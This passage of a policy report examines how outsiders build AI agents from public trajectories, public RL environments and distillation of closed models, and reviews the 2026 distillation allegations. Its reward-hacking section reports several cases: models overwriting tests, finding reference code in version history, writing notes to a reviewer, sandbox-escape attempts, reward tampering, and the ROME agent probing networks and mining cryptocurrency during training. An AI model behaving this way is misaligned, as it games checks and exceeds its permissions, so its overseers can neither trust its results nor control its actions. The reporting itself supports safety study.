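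In each experiment, they changed one choice, generated 10,000 trajectories and fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on them. They then tested the model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a 100-task sample of SWE-bench Verified, and a 100-task stand-in for Terminal-Bench that is quicker to run. To rank the options, they calculated how many standard deviations each scored above or below the average on each test, then averaged the three results. This stops a test with a wide range of scores from deciding the ranking alone.

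The source of the tasks mattered most. Across 95 sources, scores on the SWE-bench sample ran from 0% to 32.3%, and on Terminal-Bench from 0.4% to 10.9%. The untuned model scored 5.3% and 1.5% on the same tests in the same harness, so training on the worst source made it worse at both. SWE-smith's tasks ranked first overall, followed by questions from SuperUser, a computer-help forum, and, less predictably, questions from a forum about the Tezos cryptocurrency. Several collections of mathematics and competitive-programming problems, the usual material for reasoning models, ranked near the bottom.

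Studies disagree about whether SWE-smith, a synthetic dataset, trains better agents than the smaller SWE-Gym, which was built from real software changes. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that SWE-Gym trained a slightly better agent, but in Raoof and colleagues' ranking, SWE-smith beat SWE-Gym by about five points on the SWE-bench sample. The two comparisons used different student models and set-ups, and a dataset's value does seem to depend on the model trained on it. When Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on SWE-smith's published trajectories, its score rose only from 24.4% to 25.6%, although the same data had worked well on an older Qwen model.

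The later stages brought smaller gains:

- **Mixing.** Drawing equally on the four best sources gave better all-round results than using the single best, which did slightly better on software repair and much worse on Terminal-Bench.
- **Rewriting.** No way of making the tasks harder or more tightly specified gave a reliable improvement at this scale.
- **Filtering tasks.** Keeping the tasks on which GPT-5 wrote its longest answers raised the average score from 14.1 to 17.4, compared with a random choice.
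- **Filtering trajectories.** Keeping only those with at least five turns worked best of the filters tried.

The task filter is an unusual case of diffusion. GPT-5, a closed model, contributed only the length of its answer to each task. That was enough to improve another model without any of GPT-5's text in the training data.

Longer trajectories contain more text, so the gain from the five-turn filter could have come from training on more text. Raoof and colleagues tested this by training two models on the same amount of text, about 145 million tokens. The model trained on long trajectories averaged 18.0, and the one trained on a random selection averaged 14.5.

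The most surprising result in Raoof and colleagues' comparison of five teachers was that the strongest did not produce the best students. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.3-Codex scores highest of the five on these tests, but its students averaged only 11.9, while those of GLM-4.7, an older open-weight model, averaged 18.2. The finding depends mainly on this one closed model, because the open-weight teachers differed little, and Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 came out marginally ahead of GLM-4.7 on a plain average. The most likely reason for the Codex result is that closed providers often hide the full reasoning behind each action, which Shen and colleagues consider essential for good training data. If so, hiding the reasoning already gives closed developers some protection, but only a limited amount, because several open-weight models are better teachers.

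Raoof and colleagues then increased the amount of data. Recording more attempts at the same tasks stopped helping at about 31,600 examples. The Tezos forum had supplied only 997 distinct questions, so they had a language model reword these into more than 21,000 variants, without adding new underlying problems. Rewording had not helped with a small dataset, but this time the 32-billion-parameter student gained 7.7 points on the SWE-bench sample and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench as the dataset grew from 31,600 to 100,000 examples.

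### What the datasets cost and how they compare

The published figures cover different things, so a direct comparison of cost isn't possible:

| Dataset | Trajectories | Teacher | Main target | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 5,016 used, from 50,137 tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | Software repair | $1,360 to make the tasks |
| SERA | Over 200,000, about 25,000 used for the main model | GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.5-Air (open-weight) | Software repair | $2,000 for data and training, or 40 GPU-days |
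| Nemotron-Terminal | About 490,000, most of them released | DeepSeek-V3.2 (open-weight) | Terminal work | 128 GPUs for the largest model, hours not given |
| OpenThoughts-Agent | 100,000 | GLM-4.7 (open-weight) | Agent work in general | About 480 GPU-hours for the final training run |

SWE-smith's $1,360 excludes the cost of the teacher's attempts. Shen and colleagues put this at about $0.52 per trajectory, which would add about $2,600 for the 5,016 trajectories that Yang and colleagues used. Shen and colleagues also estimate that SERA matches SWE-smith's performance at 1/57 of the cost and RL's at 1/26. They got these ratios from curves fitted to their own results, so the ratios are less precise than they appear.

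The figure of 480 GPU-hours for OpenThoughts-Agent is the five hours that Raoof and colleagues report for the run, multiplied by 96 chips. Their timings are inconsistent. In the main text, they put one training run of the 8-billion-parameter model at 160 GPU-hours, but the hours and chips in the appendix imply 384. They also report in the appendix that the small model took six times as long as the large one on 100,000 examples, which is hard to believe. The final run may have taken several thousand GPU-hours. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1, that would still cost no more than tens of thousands of dollars, excluding the cost of running the teacher.

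The experiments used far more compute than the final run appears to have used. The 95 tests of task sources alone took about 15,200 GPU-hours, at 160 each. Anyone can now read the ranking and skip those tests, and Aguirre's accounting rules would not count the compute saved.

### Do the datasets teach a benchmark or an ability?

It is reasonable to suspect that these datasets train models to pass particular tests. Raoof and colleagues chose their sources by their scores on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench, and two of their four final sources consist of software issues in the style of SWE-bench. Shen and colleagues showed the teacher an example from SWE-bench Verified and asked it to copy the format when describing its changes. Their single-codebase experiments used three projects that together supply 70% of the benchmark. However, they stress that none of their data contains the benchmark's bug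 reports or repairs, and Pi and colleagues deleted every prompt that shared a run of 14 words with a Terminal-Bench task.

Precautions like these stop a student from memorising answers, but they can't show whether what it learned is useful elsewhere. Raoof and colleagues therefore kept five further benchmarks out of their experiments and ran them only at the end. Each model below started from Qwen3-32B, and each figure is the better result from two harnesses where they tried more than one:

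| Test | Untuned | SERA | Nemotron-Terminal | OpenThoughts-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.1 | 49.4 | 41.9 | 54.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 7.5 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| *Held out:* Aider Polyglot (editing code in six languages) | 28.9 | 26.7 | 24.9 | 32.4 |
| *Held out:* BFCL-Parity (calling software functions) | 68.3 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 85.9 |
| *Held out:* MedAgentBench (working with patient records) | 6.8 | 15.6 | 62.6 | 47.8 |
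| *Held out:* GAIA-127 (general research questions) | 9.7 | 8.7 | 22.3 | 23.6 |
| *Held out:* FinanceAgent-Terminal (company filings) | 9.3 | 17.3 | 40.7 | 44.0 |
| Average of all seven | 22.8 | 28.1 | 40.9 | 44.8 |

The objection holds for the narrow datasets. SERA gained 20 points on software repair and an average of about 3 on the five held-out tests. SWE-smith's student, which started from a different Qwen model, gained about 31 points on SWE-bench Verified and lost nearly 4 on the held-out average, mostly because it got much worse at calling functions. The most extreme case is OpenSWE-32B, another software-repair model. Its developers reported 62.4% on SWE-bench Verified, but it scored zero on both the finance test and GAIA. Raoof and colleagues could not reproduce the 62.4% and measured 44.0% on their 100-task sample, although the developers had shared their harness settings.

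OpenThoughts-Agent gained an average of 22 points on the five held-out tests, as much as on the two benchmarks used to design it. Nemotron-Terminal gained 19 points on the held-out tests, although Pi and colleagues built it only for Terminal-Bench, and it beat OpenThoughts-Agent on patient records by a wide margin. Terminal-Bench covers many kinds of work, so a dataset aimed at it has to be varied too. Variety in the tasks seems to matter more than whether the builder was targeting a benchmark.

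The size of the gain on patient records suggests that the students learned how to carry a task through in a terminal. Fine-tuning on software faults and forum questions can't have taught them much medicine, so the untuned model most likely had enough knowledge already. It could write a correct function call about two times in three, yet it completed only 7% of the medical tasks, which require a series of steps in a live system. All seven tests ran in harnesses much like those in the training data, so the results show that the skill carries over to new subjects, but they are weaker evidence that it carries over to new kinds of interface, such as a web browser or a phone. On Aider Polyglot, where the untuned model was already fairly good, the gain was under 4 points.

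The spread of general competence at carrying out tasks is a bigger problem for a tool-only regime than the spread of a trick for passing one benchmark. Qwen3-32B is not expert enough for Aguirre's stricter tier, but the experiment suggests that a public dataset and roughly a few thousand dollars of computing can teach a knowledgeable model to act on what it knows. Raoof and colleagues accept that agent models are dual-use and could take unauthorised actions on shared systems. They ask people who deploy these models to use isolated environments and human oversight, but a downloader can ignore this advice.

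### The distance to stronger models

The teacher, GLM-4.7, averages 55.7 on the same seven tests, so the student closed about two thirds of the gap between the untuned model and its teacher. Other open-weight models score higher, with 63.2 for Kimi K2.5 and 62.4 for GLM-5. For closed models, Pi and colleagues report Terminal-Bench scores from early 2026 of 57.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, 56.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 54.0% for GPT-5.2, all in the same simple harness. OpenThoughts-Agent's 26.2% is less than half of any of these. Developers have since released stronger closed models, so the gap was probably wider by October 2026.

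The benchmarks are imperfect. In May 2026 the maintainers of Terminal-Bench issued version 2.1, which corrected 28 of the 89 tasks because instructions did not match the tests, machines lacked the resources a task needed, or outside software had changed. Raoof and colleagues report that the correction changed some leading agents' scores by as much as 12 points, against 3 for the one mid-sized model they retested. Comparisons on the old version are therefore less accurate for leading agents. SWE-bench Verified's bug reports and their fixes are public, so a base model's pretraining data may include some of the answers, and outsiders can't check this when the developer keeps the data secret.

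OpenThoughts-Agent's student compares less well with newer open-weight models. Qwen3.5-27B, a model of similar size released in February 2026, averages 57.8 on the seven tests without further fine-tuning. Qwen3.5-9B, with less than a third of the student's parameters, averages 42.7, only two points behind it. An outsider would have got a higher average by downloading Qwen3.5-27B than by fine-tuning the older Qwen model on the best public data. Raoof and colleagues kept the older base so that their experiments would be comparable, and they leave open how much the data would add to Qwen3.5. It might add less, because the developer has presumably already trained the newer model on plenty of agent data.

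While companies keep releasing capable open-weight agents, public trajectories are a secondary way for agent abilities to spread. They would matter more if a rule stopped new releases of agents, because they supply much of what the older base models lack.

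## What can outsiders train with public reinforcement-learning environments?

Training on public trajectories teaches a model what a stronger model can already do. Reinforcement learning in an environment doesn't need a stronger model, because the score comes from running code. An outsider with an open-weight model, environments and enough chips could therefore keep improving agents even if all stronger models became unavailable. But the model must already be able to solve some of the tasks, and the scores must reward what the builder wants, which even the largest developers find hard to get right.

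### One repair as a series of calls

A training program controls an environment through a few standard calls, usually named *reset*, *step* and *close*, plus a scoring function.

*Reset* starts a container, a sealed copy of the broken library with the exact versions of everything it depends on, and returns the bug report. Each command the model writes becomes one *step* call, which runs the command inside the container and returns the output a programmer would see. For example, a search for the function's name returns a file name and a line number. When the model signals that it has finished, the scoring function copies in the hidden tests, runs them and returns 1 or 0. *Close* then deletes the container.

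If the model makes sixteen attempts, the program calls *reset* sixteen times, and each call must produce the same broken library. *Let It Flow* (2025), a report on the agent ROME, uses a typical format in which each task consists of written instructions, a build script that fixes the software versions, and tests. The ROME team uploaded the tests only after the agent had finished.

Checking an attempt at a software task is slower than checking the answer to a mathematics question, which is why DeepSeek left software out of R1's large-scale RL. The ROME paper cites earlier measurements in which producing the attempts accounted for about 70% of the cost of RL training. Running the environments alone can take more than 15% of the time. The containers also need a lot of storage, with 295 GB for SWE-smith and 4 TB for R2E-Gym, another public collection of software tasks.

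### The public supply

In mid-2025, most discussion of RL environments was about start-ups that built them to sell to a few large closed laboratories. Prime Intellect, which makes open training software, worried that open models would fall further behind if good environments stayed expensive and private. On 27 August 2025 it opened a public alternative, described in its *Environments Hub* (2025). More than 30 researchers and companies had already contributed during a private trial. Each environment on the hub is an ordinary Python package that anyone can install. Prime Intellect also offered to pay for particular environments it wanted for training INTELLECT-3, a planned fully open model intended to be strong at agent work.

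Meta and Hugging Face followed with OpenEnv on 23 October 2025, announced in Hugging Face's *Building the Open Agent Ecosystem Together* (2025). It includes a shared collection of environments, but its main contribution is a common interface that lets any training program run any compliant environment without special code. The same environment can also be used in deployment after training.

On 8 June 2026, control of OpenEnv passed to a committee. Hugging Face's *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) lists nine members: Meta's PyTorch team, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Prime Intellect, Reflection, Unsloth, Modal, Mercor and Fleet AI. The project's documentation, Hugging Face's *OpenEnv*, later added Microsoft and RadixArk, and still called the software experimental. According to the June post, the project exists because leading companies train their models inside their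 own harnesses, and developers of open models want the same advantage.

The documentation describes ready-made environments for games, coding and web browsing but doesn't give a total. A total would mean little, because one package can hold a single game or tens of thousands of tasks. SWE-smith, for example, has grown to 59,136 tasks.

### What teams have trained

Three projects show what RL on such tasks can do for software repair, measured on SWE-bench Verified:

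| Agent | Starting model | Tasks used for RL | Computing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (2025) | Qwen3-32B | 4,500 from R2E-Gym | 64 H100 chips for six days | 42.2% with one attempt, 59.0% when choosing among 16 |
| ROME (December 2025) | Qwen3-MoE | About 2,000, selected from 60,000 | RL came after 800 billion tokens of further pretraining, then SFT | 57.4% |
| Agent Lightning v1.0 (August 2026) | Qwen3.5-9B | About 6,000 from SWE-smith | "Modest", with no chip count | 56.4%, up from 41.8% |

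DeepSWE is the cleanest test of public environments, because its developers used RL alone. Training took about 9,200 chip-hours, based on figures from Together AI, a cloud company that worked on the model. That is about $18,000 at the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for R1. *DeepSWE-Preview*, Agentica's page accompanying the model's weights, gives a headline score of 59.0%, which depends on making 16 attempts at each task and using a separate checking step to pick the most promising one. The single-attempt score of 42.2% is the fairer measure of what training added. Without this training, Qwen3-32B scored 24.4% in tests by Shen and colleagues and 29.1% in tests by Raoof and colleagues, so the gain was probably between 13 and 18 points, allowing for different harnesses.

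The same model scored higher when trained by imitation. Together AI later ran Qwen3-Coder-480B, a much larger open-weight model, on 51,000 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and a third public collection, and kept 155,000 successful trajectories. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on them raised its single-attempt score to 59.4%. This method also depended on the environments, which supplied the tasks and the tests used to select successful trajectories. As long as strong open-weight models are available to imitate, public environments may be more useful for recording those models' trajectories than for running RL.

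ROME used both methods. Before running RL, its builders trained the model on about 500 billion tokens of code and reasoning and 300 billion tokens of trajectories, including some from Anthropic's closed Claude models, then fine-tuned it on roughly a million examples. For RL, they started with 60,000 candidate tasks, estimated the difficulty of each from how often several models passed it, and kept about 2,000 of moderate difficulty. ROME scored 24.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly less than the 26.2% of OpenThoughts-Agent, which used neither RL nor the extra pretraining. The starting models and harnesses differ, but the comparison gives little reason to think that RL made ROME strong.

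*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a small team can get a useful gain from RL alone. Qwen3.5-9B gained 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified after training on about 6,000 tasks. To choose them, the team ran the untrained model four times on each candidate task and dropped those it solved every time. The final set had about 5,000 tasks that the model solved sometimes and 1,000 that it never solved, which the team added so that the set would not be too easy. The training software is only about 3,500 lines long, and the team published all of it along with the scripts.

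Training the model inside mini-SWE-agent, an existing public harness, caused a problem that mathematics training doesn't have. A harness may shorten the conversation or hand part of a task to a second copy of the model, and even unchanged text may be split into tokens differently the next time the program reads it. In each case, the training program has to cut one attempt into several pieces. In the coding runs, 36% of attempts stayed whole, and the average attempt produced 2.4 pieces.

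Suppose a successful attempt, scored 1, yields three pieces and a failed attempt, scored 0, yields one. If the program averages scores over attempts, the average is 1/2, and the simple version of RL gives weights of +0.5 for success and −0.5 for failure. If it averages over pieces, the average is 3/4, so each successful piece gets only +0.25 and the failure gets −0.75. The weights then depend on where the program cuts the attempts. Existing public frameworks differed in which average they used. The run that treated each attempt as one unit throughout reached 38.2% on the team's own validation tasks, against 35.0% for the run that counted pieces. The team set aside only about 400 tasks for testing, so a difference of that size could be chance.

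DeepSWE's training code is public too, and the documentation for rLLM, the framework its developers used, explains how to run it. The documentation recommends a cluster of cloud machines with many CPUs each, because thousands of containers have to run alongside the GPUs. Someone repeating these results needs to know how to run such a cluster as well as how to train a model.

### More tasks or more worlds?

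In *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (October 2026), He, Chen and colleagues tried to measure how much better agents will get if outsiders keep publishing environments. They separately varied the number of distinct tasks ($D_T$), the number of distinct environments ($D_E$), and the average number of attempts at each pairing of a task with an environment ($D_\tau$). An environment counts as distinct only if its tools, the form of its data, its rules or its checker differ, so a new starting state isn't enough.

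They converted the success rate $p$ into a loss, $L = -\log p$, and fitted this law:

$$L - L_\infty = A\,D_T^{-\alpha_T} + B\,D_E^{-\alpha_E} + C\,D_\tau^{-\alpha_\tau} + I$$

$L_\infty$ is the loss that no amount of data removes, and $I$ corrects for interactions between the quantities. Each exponent $\alpha$ measures how quickly the loss falls as that quantity grows. For the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, working on mathematics with a code tool, the exponents were 0.41 for environments, 0.26 for tasks and 0.11 for attempts. Doubling the number of environments therefore cuts the corresponding term by about a quarter ($2^{-0.41} \approx 0.75$), while doubling the tasks cuts its term by about 16% and doubling the attempts by about 7%.

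Suppose an agent succeeds 30% of the time and could reach 60% with unlimited environments. Its loss is 1.20, which is 0.69 above the lowest possible loss of 0.51. Doubling the number of environments cuts that gap to 0.52 and raises the success rate to about 36%. Under the same assumptions, doubling the number of attempts would raise it to only about 32%.

The order (environments, then tasks, then attempts) was the same in all 21 combinations of model, algorithm and subject tested, including web browsing and software repair. Each sweep varied one quantity 32-fold and held the other two fixed. With few environments, extra tasks brought almost no improvement.

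The number of different worlds, such as separate software projects, apps or websites, matters most. He, Chen and colleagues compared training on 64 variants of one software project with training on eight variants of each of eight projects. With the same computing and number of environments, using eight projects raised success on projects the model had never seen from 18.0% to 26.1%. The fitted exponent was 0.44 for worlds, 0.28 for variants of the same world, and about 0.28 for tasks. SWE-smith's 59,136 tasks come from only 128 projects, so by this measure it is less varied than it appears from the task count. A hub where many people each contribute different software increases the number of worlds.

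Adding environments helps less as the supply grows. Under the fitted law, the tested 32-fold increase in environments removes about 76% of the part of the loss that depends on environments. One more doubling, which requires as many new environments as everyone has built so far, would remove about 6% of the original amount. If the law holds for public collections, outsiders would lose less from a rule against publishing new environments the later it took effect. They would lose more in kinds of work that still have few public environments.

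Generating environments is also cheap. In the study, a synthetic environment cost about $4.10, a task $0.18 and a trajectory $0.02. When synthetic and real environments were mixed equally, a synthetic one was worth about 0.71 of a real one. The study's law predicted that the best allocation of the training budget for a 14-billion-parameter model would include 500 environments, which would cost about $2,000 to generate. Trained that way, the model succeeded on 51.3% of test tasks, compared with 42.9% when the same budget went almost entirely into repeated attempts. A ban on publishing environments might therefore achieve little unless it also covered the methods for generating them, since an outsider with a capable model could make a new set.

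The whole run used about 8 × 10^19 FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of Aguirre's cap on training, so it would add almost nothing to the base model's total.

These results come from models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and nobody has tested the law at the scale of the strongest agents. He, Chen and colleagues claim only the order of the exponents, not their exact values. They also concede that, at the costs of software repair, environments and tasks deserve about equal shares of the budget. Their calculation stops favouring new environments over cheaper data at about $40 per environment, and a real software project with a working checker may cost more than that to prepare.

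### When the score rewards the wrong thing

RL strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score. A model that gets a high score without doing the task is *reward hacking*, and RL can favour this over doing the task properly.

A model might make sixteen attempts at a hard repair. Two of its fourteen honest attempts succeed, and in the remaining two attempts it overwrites the tests so that they always pass. Four attempts therefore score 1 and the average score is 0.25, which gives each passing attempt a weight of +0.75 and each failure −0.25. The weights of the two cheating attempts add up to +1.5, and those of the honest attempts add up to 2 × 0.75 − 12 × 0.25 = −1.5. On balance, the update makes cheating more likely and honest attempts less likely, and the effect is strongest on the hard tasks that builders want the model to learn from.

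*Steering RL Training*, a study of ways to prevent reward hacking, demonstrates the behavior in a public environment built for the purpose. Qwen3-4B had to solve programming puzzles but could also overwrite the function that ran the tests. Nobody had trained or prompted it to cheat, but within 80 to 100 steps of RL it learned to overwrite the function in every run the researchers observed. When they tested it afterwards, it did so 79% of the time.

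Environments made from real software have less obvious loopholes. During the training of Agent Lightning's coding agent, the model searched the project's version history for the original code and downloaded the correct source from the internet with four or five different tools. The researchers discovered this by using AI agents to read the records of attempts, then hid the version history and blocked most network access.

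The data also had simpler faults. In the released version of SWE-smith, 18,033 of 59,136 tasks (30%) had no problem description, and another 1,265 lacked the broken version of the code. These faults waste computing but are easy to filter out. Tests that accept wrong answers are harder to find. The ROME team used a separate AI reviewer, which ran a known solution to check that each task was solvable and then looked for ways to pass the tests without meeting the goal.

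The most detailed account from a large developer is Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. In April it stopped all changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after repair. Some faults were still missed because human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

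In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview because the model had begun to address notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also begun to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty.

Anthropic tested how much damage bad environments can do by training a large model on 80 real environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems, and it was willing to tamper with its own reward function. Several of Anthropic's released models did not behave this badly in the same tests. The experiment is an extreme case because every environment had a fault, and another model simulated all the tools. Anthropic also says that cheating in training is not the only cause of such behaviour. But Fortune (2026) reports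 that OpenAI has also pointed to its own RL environments as part of the problem, and Anthropic expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

The agent can also do harm while it trains. During RL, the ROME agent probed the internal network, opened a hidden connection to an outside machine and used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency, though it was not instructed to do any of this. The ROME team learned of the probing from a firewall alert at Alibaba Cloud.

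Anthropic has automated reviews, specialist staff and the authority to stop its own training, yet more than a tenth of its environments still had faults. Someone who downloads a package from a public hub can rely only on the contributor's checks and their own. Hugging Face lists automatic checks of environment quality among the next steps for OpenEnv. Until these exist, public RL may be limited by the number of trustworthy environments rather than the number available. The same faults also make outsiders' agents less safe, because a model trained on flawed public tasks may learn to cheat while its scores rise.

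### Training environments and evaluations

A regulator who wanted to slow this route would have trouble defining what to restrict, because the same files can be used to evaluate an agent or to train one. Prime Intellect says in its documentation that RL environments and agent evaluations are "basically the same thing", since both consist of a dataset, a harness and scoring rules. In either case a program calls *reset*, then *step* until the agent finishes, and then the scoring function. An evaluator records the average score, while a trainer uses each score to update the model's weights. The Environments Hub offers the same packages for both purposes.

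SWE-bench Verified has about a quarter as many tasks as the roughly 2,000 that ROME's builders used for RL. Training on the benchmark would ruin it as a measure of the model's ability but could still improve the model, and someone could combine several benchmarks to match ROME's set in size. A ban on publishing training environments would therefore either cover benchmarks too or exempt them, and an exemption would let publishers avoid the ban by relabeling any environment as an evaluation.

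A training environment can be much like ordinary software. OpenEnv deliberately leaves scoring to other libraries, so a package that follows its standard can be a working software world with no scoring rule. SWE-smith's scores come from tests that programmers wrote for their own projects, long before anyone used them for training. Any public software project with a good set of tests can be made into an environment.

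Restricting access to an environment might work better than restricting its content. If the publisher ran the environment on its own servers and returned only the results, it could count the attempts. Testing a model on 500 tasks with 16 attempts each takes 8,000 attempts, while each main run in the scaling study used about two million. A limit between those figures would allow most evaluation and block most training of that kind. OpenEnv environments already run as web services, so the technical change would be small. But the limit would not affect environments that people have already downloaded, and the publisher would have to pay for the servers. Safety researchers could also no longer read the tests to look for faults.

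Some environments exist only for safety research. The one in *Steering RL Training* teaches a small model to cheat so that researchers can compare ways to stop the cheating. It contains programming tasks, a harness and a scoring rule, so a ban on publishing training environments would cover it unless the ban exempted research.

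## Can closed models pass on their abilities through their answers?

Providers of closed models already limit access in the way just suggested for environments. But customers still receive the answers, which are all that SFT needs from a teacher, so every answer a customer buys can become training data.

### What a customer can collect

Customers choose the questions they ask a closed model, so they can target whatever their own model does badly. They can also run the closed model in their own harness and record a full trajectory in a few dozen requests. This works even if the provider sells the model only as a question-answering tool, because the customer's harness carries out the actions. If a tool-only regime left strong question-answering systems on sale, customers could use them to make training data for agents, unless providers refused such requests.

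The answers are useful for RL as well as for imitation. A buyer can ask the closed model to grade an attempt against a list of criteria and use the grade as the reward, which extends RL to work that no simple program can check. The buyer can also ask it to invent practice tasks. Anthropic alleges in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that rivals used its Claude models for both purposes.

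A published dataset records one model at one time, on tasks someone else chose, but anyone can inspect it, copy it and train on it without asking. A developer that buys answers from a closed model gets a private supply and can switch to the newest model when it comes out. Anthropic says that when it released a new model during a campaign by the Chinese company MiniMax, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. However, the provider can raise prices, refuse requests, hide the model's reasoning or close the account, none of which affects a dataset that people have already downloaded.

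Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate technique. The dispute is about using it on someone else's model against the owner's terms.

### The allegations of 2026

OpenAI wrote to the US House Select Committee on China on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of distilling American models to train the successor to R1, according to Bloomberg's report in the Taipei Times (2026). Reuters, in *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, carried by The News, also quoted a claim that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect American models' answers. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters. Google complained of a single campaign that sent more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini model, as The Decoder reported in *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*.

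On 23 February, Anthropic alleged that three Chinese companies had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic says it identified each company with high confidence from technical records, which it summarises in its post but doesn't reproduce.

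On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and listed the models each had allegedly used.

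China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the accusation had no basis in fact or law. In a statement quoted by the state newspaper Global Times in *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide and accused the United States of double standards. It said that American companies' own research reports disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models, and it objected to the geographic restrictions in American user agreements. The Business Times (2026) reported in *China ‘willing’ to hold AI talks with US despite row over models* that the ministry offered talks but threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. The six companies did not respond to requests for comment.

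The counter-charge is accurate but incomplete. Nvidia used DeepSeek-V3.2 to write training data for its own models and said so. But DeepSeek gives away its models' weights, and its licence for R1 expressly allowed distillation, whereas the American companies' terms forbid the use they complain of. The charge of double standards is stronger when applied to the American developers' own training data. Media organisations and artists are suing them, saying the companies trained on their work without permission or payment, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*.

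On 30 September, OpenAI made a more specific allegation in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (2026), which describes an attempt in July to extract the reasoning that its models hide from customers. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but offered no hard evidence, according to Johnson's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026). OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users and conceded that the attempts had not necessarily succeeded. It did not give a success rate or say which models the campaign had targeted, as Tom's Hardware pointed out in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. In July, Moonshot had denied using distillation to make its Kimi K3 model.

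### How much did the accused models gain?

The evidence that Chinese companies collected many answers is fairly strong. Several American companies report it separately, and Anthropic gives counts. The evidence of what those answers added to any particular model is much weaker.

Anthropic claims that the companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but gives no estimate of the gain. It also has an interest in this conclusion, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that critics wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed. The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is central. Scale and sophistication show how hard the companies tried, but a company can spend heavily on data that helps only a little. The agencies may also have intelligence that they can't publish.

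The dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of them came out after that period, GPT-5 in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September, and DeepSeek had already released the original R1 in January. The agencies may mean later versions of R1 and V3, but most of the listed models can't have contributed to the original R1. For that model, the evidence is DeepSeek's denial to its peer reviewers and other teams' success with RL alone.

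If an agent trajectory takes 40 exchanges, the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic counted from MiniMax would make 325,000 trajectories, more than three times as many as in the OpenThoughts-Agent dataset. At the 52 cents per trajectory that Shen and colleagues estimated for SWE-smith, they would cost about $170,000. SWE-smith's student model improved greatly at software repair after training on about 5,000 Claude trajectories, so MiniMax's could plausibly teach a model a lot about agent work. Anthropic counted 150,000 exchanges from DeepSeek, whose own model wrote more than five times as many examples for R1. That count covers only the traffic Anthropic detected on its own models, but if the total was close to that, Claude's contribution was probably minor.

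The gain probably also depends on whether the buyer can see the model's reasoning. GPT-5.3-Codex was a poor teacher in Raoof and colleagues' tests, most likely because its reasoning was hidden. This would explain why anyone would try to extract hidden reasoning.

Measurements of the gap between countries don't settle the question either. Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, testified that distillation had helped cut the American lead from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. Just Security, a law and policy journal, compares this with a finding by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, which has no product to protect. The institute found that open-weight models trailed closed ones on cyber abilities by 6 to 10 months in 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in mid-2026. The institute's figures support a modest narrowing, but published recipes, more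 chips and better research would also narrow the gap.

Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, made a more limited claim in a White House memorandum of 23 April 2026. In ASIS International's paraphrase, he wrote that distillation lets foreign companies release products that appear to perform comparably on selected benchmarks at a fraction of the cost. Because the claim covers only selected benchmarks, some of the apparent gain could be narrow, like the gains of the student models trained on software repair in SERA and SWE-smith.

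A direct test would be to train the same model twice, once with the closed model's answers and once without them. Only the accused companies have what they need to run this test on their own models.

### Why American law fits badly

Aishwarya Tiwari, a law student writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s website, reviews four branches of American law and concludes that distillation is "not obviously illegal".

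A model's answers generally have no copyright for a distiller to infringe. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court held that copyright requires a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Even if the answers were copyrighted, the distiller might have a fair use defence. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a trial court held that training a model on lawfully obtained books was fair use, while keeping a library of pirated copies was not. AI companies that rely on this ruling to defend their own training would find it awkward to argue that training on their models' answers is not fair use.

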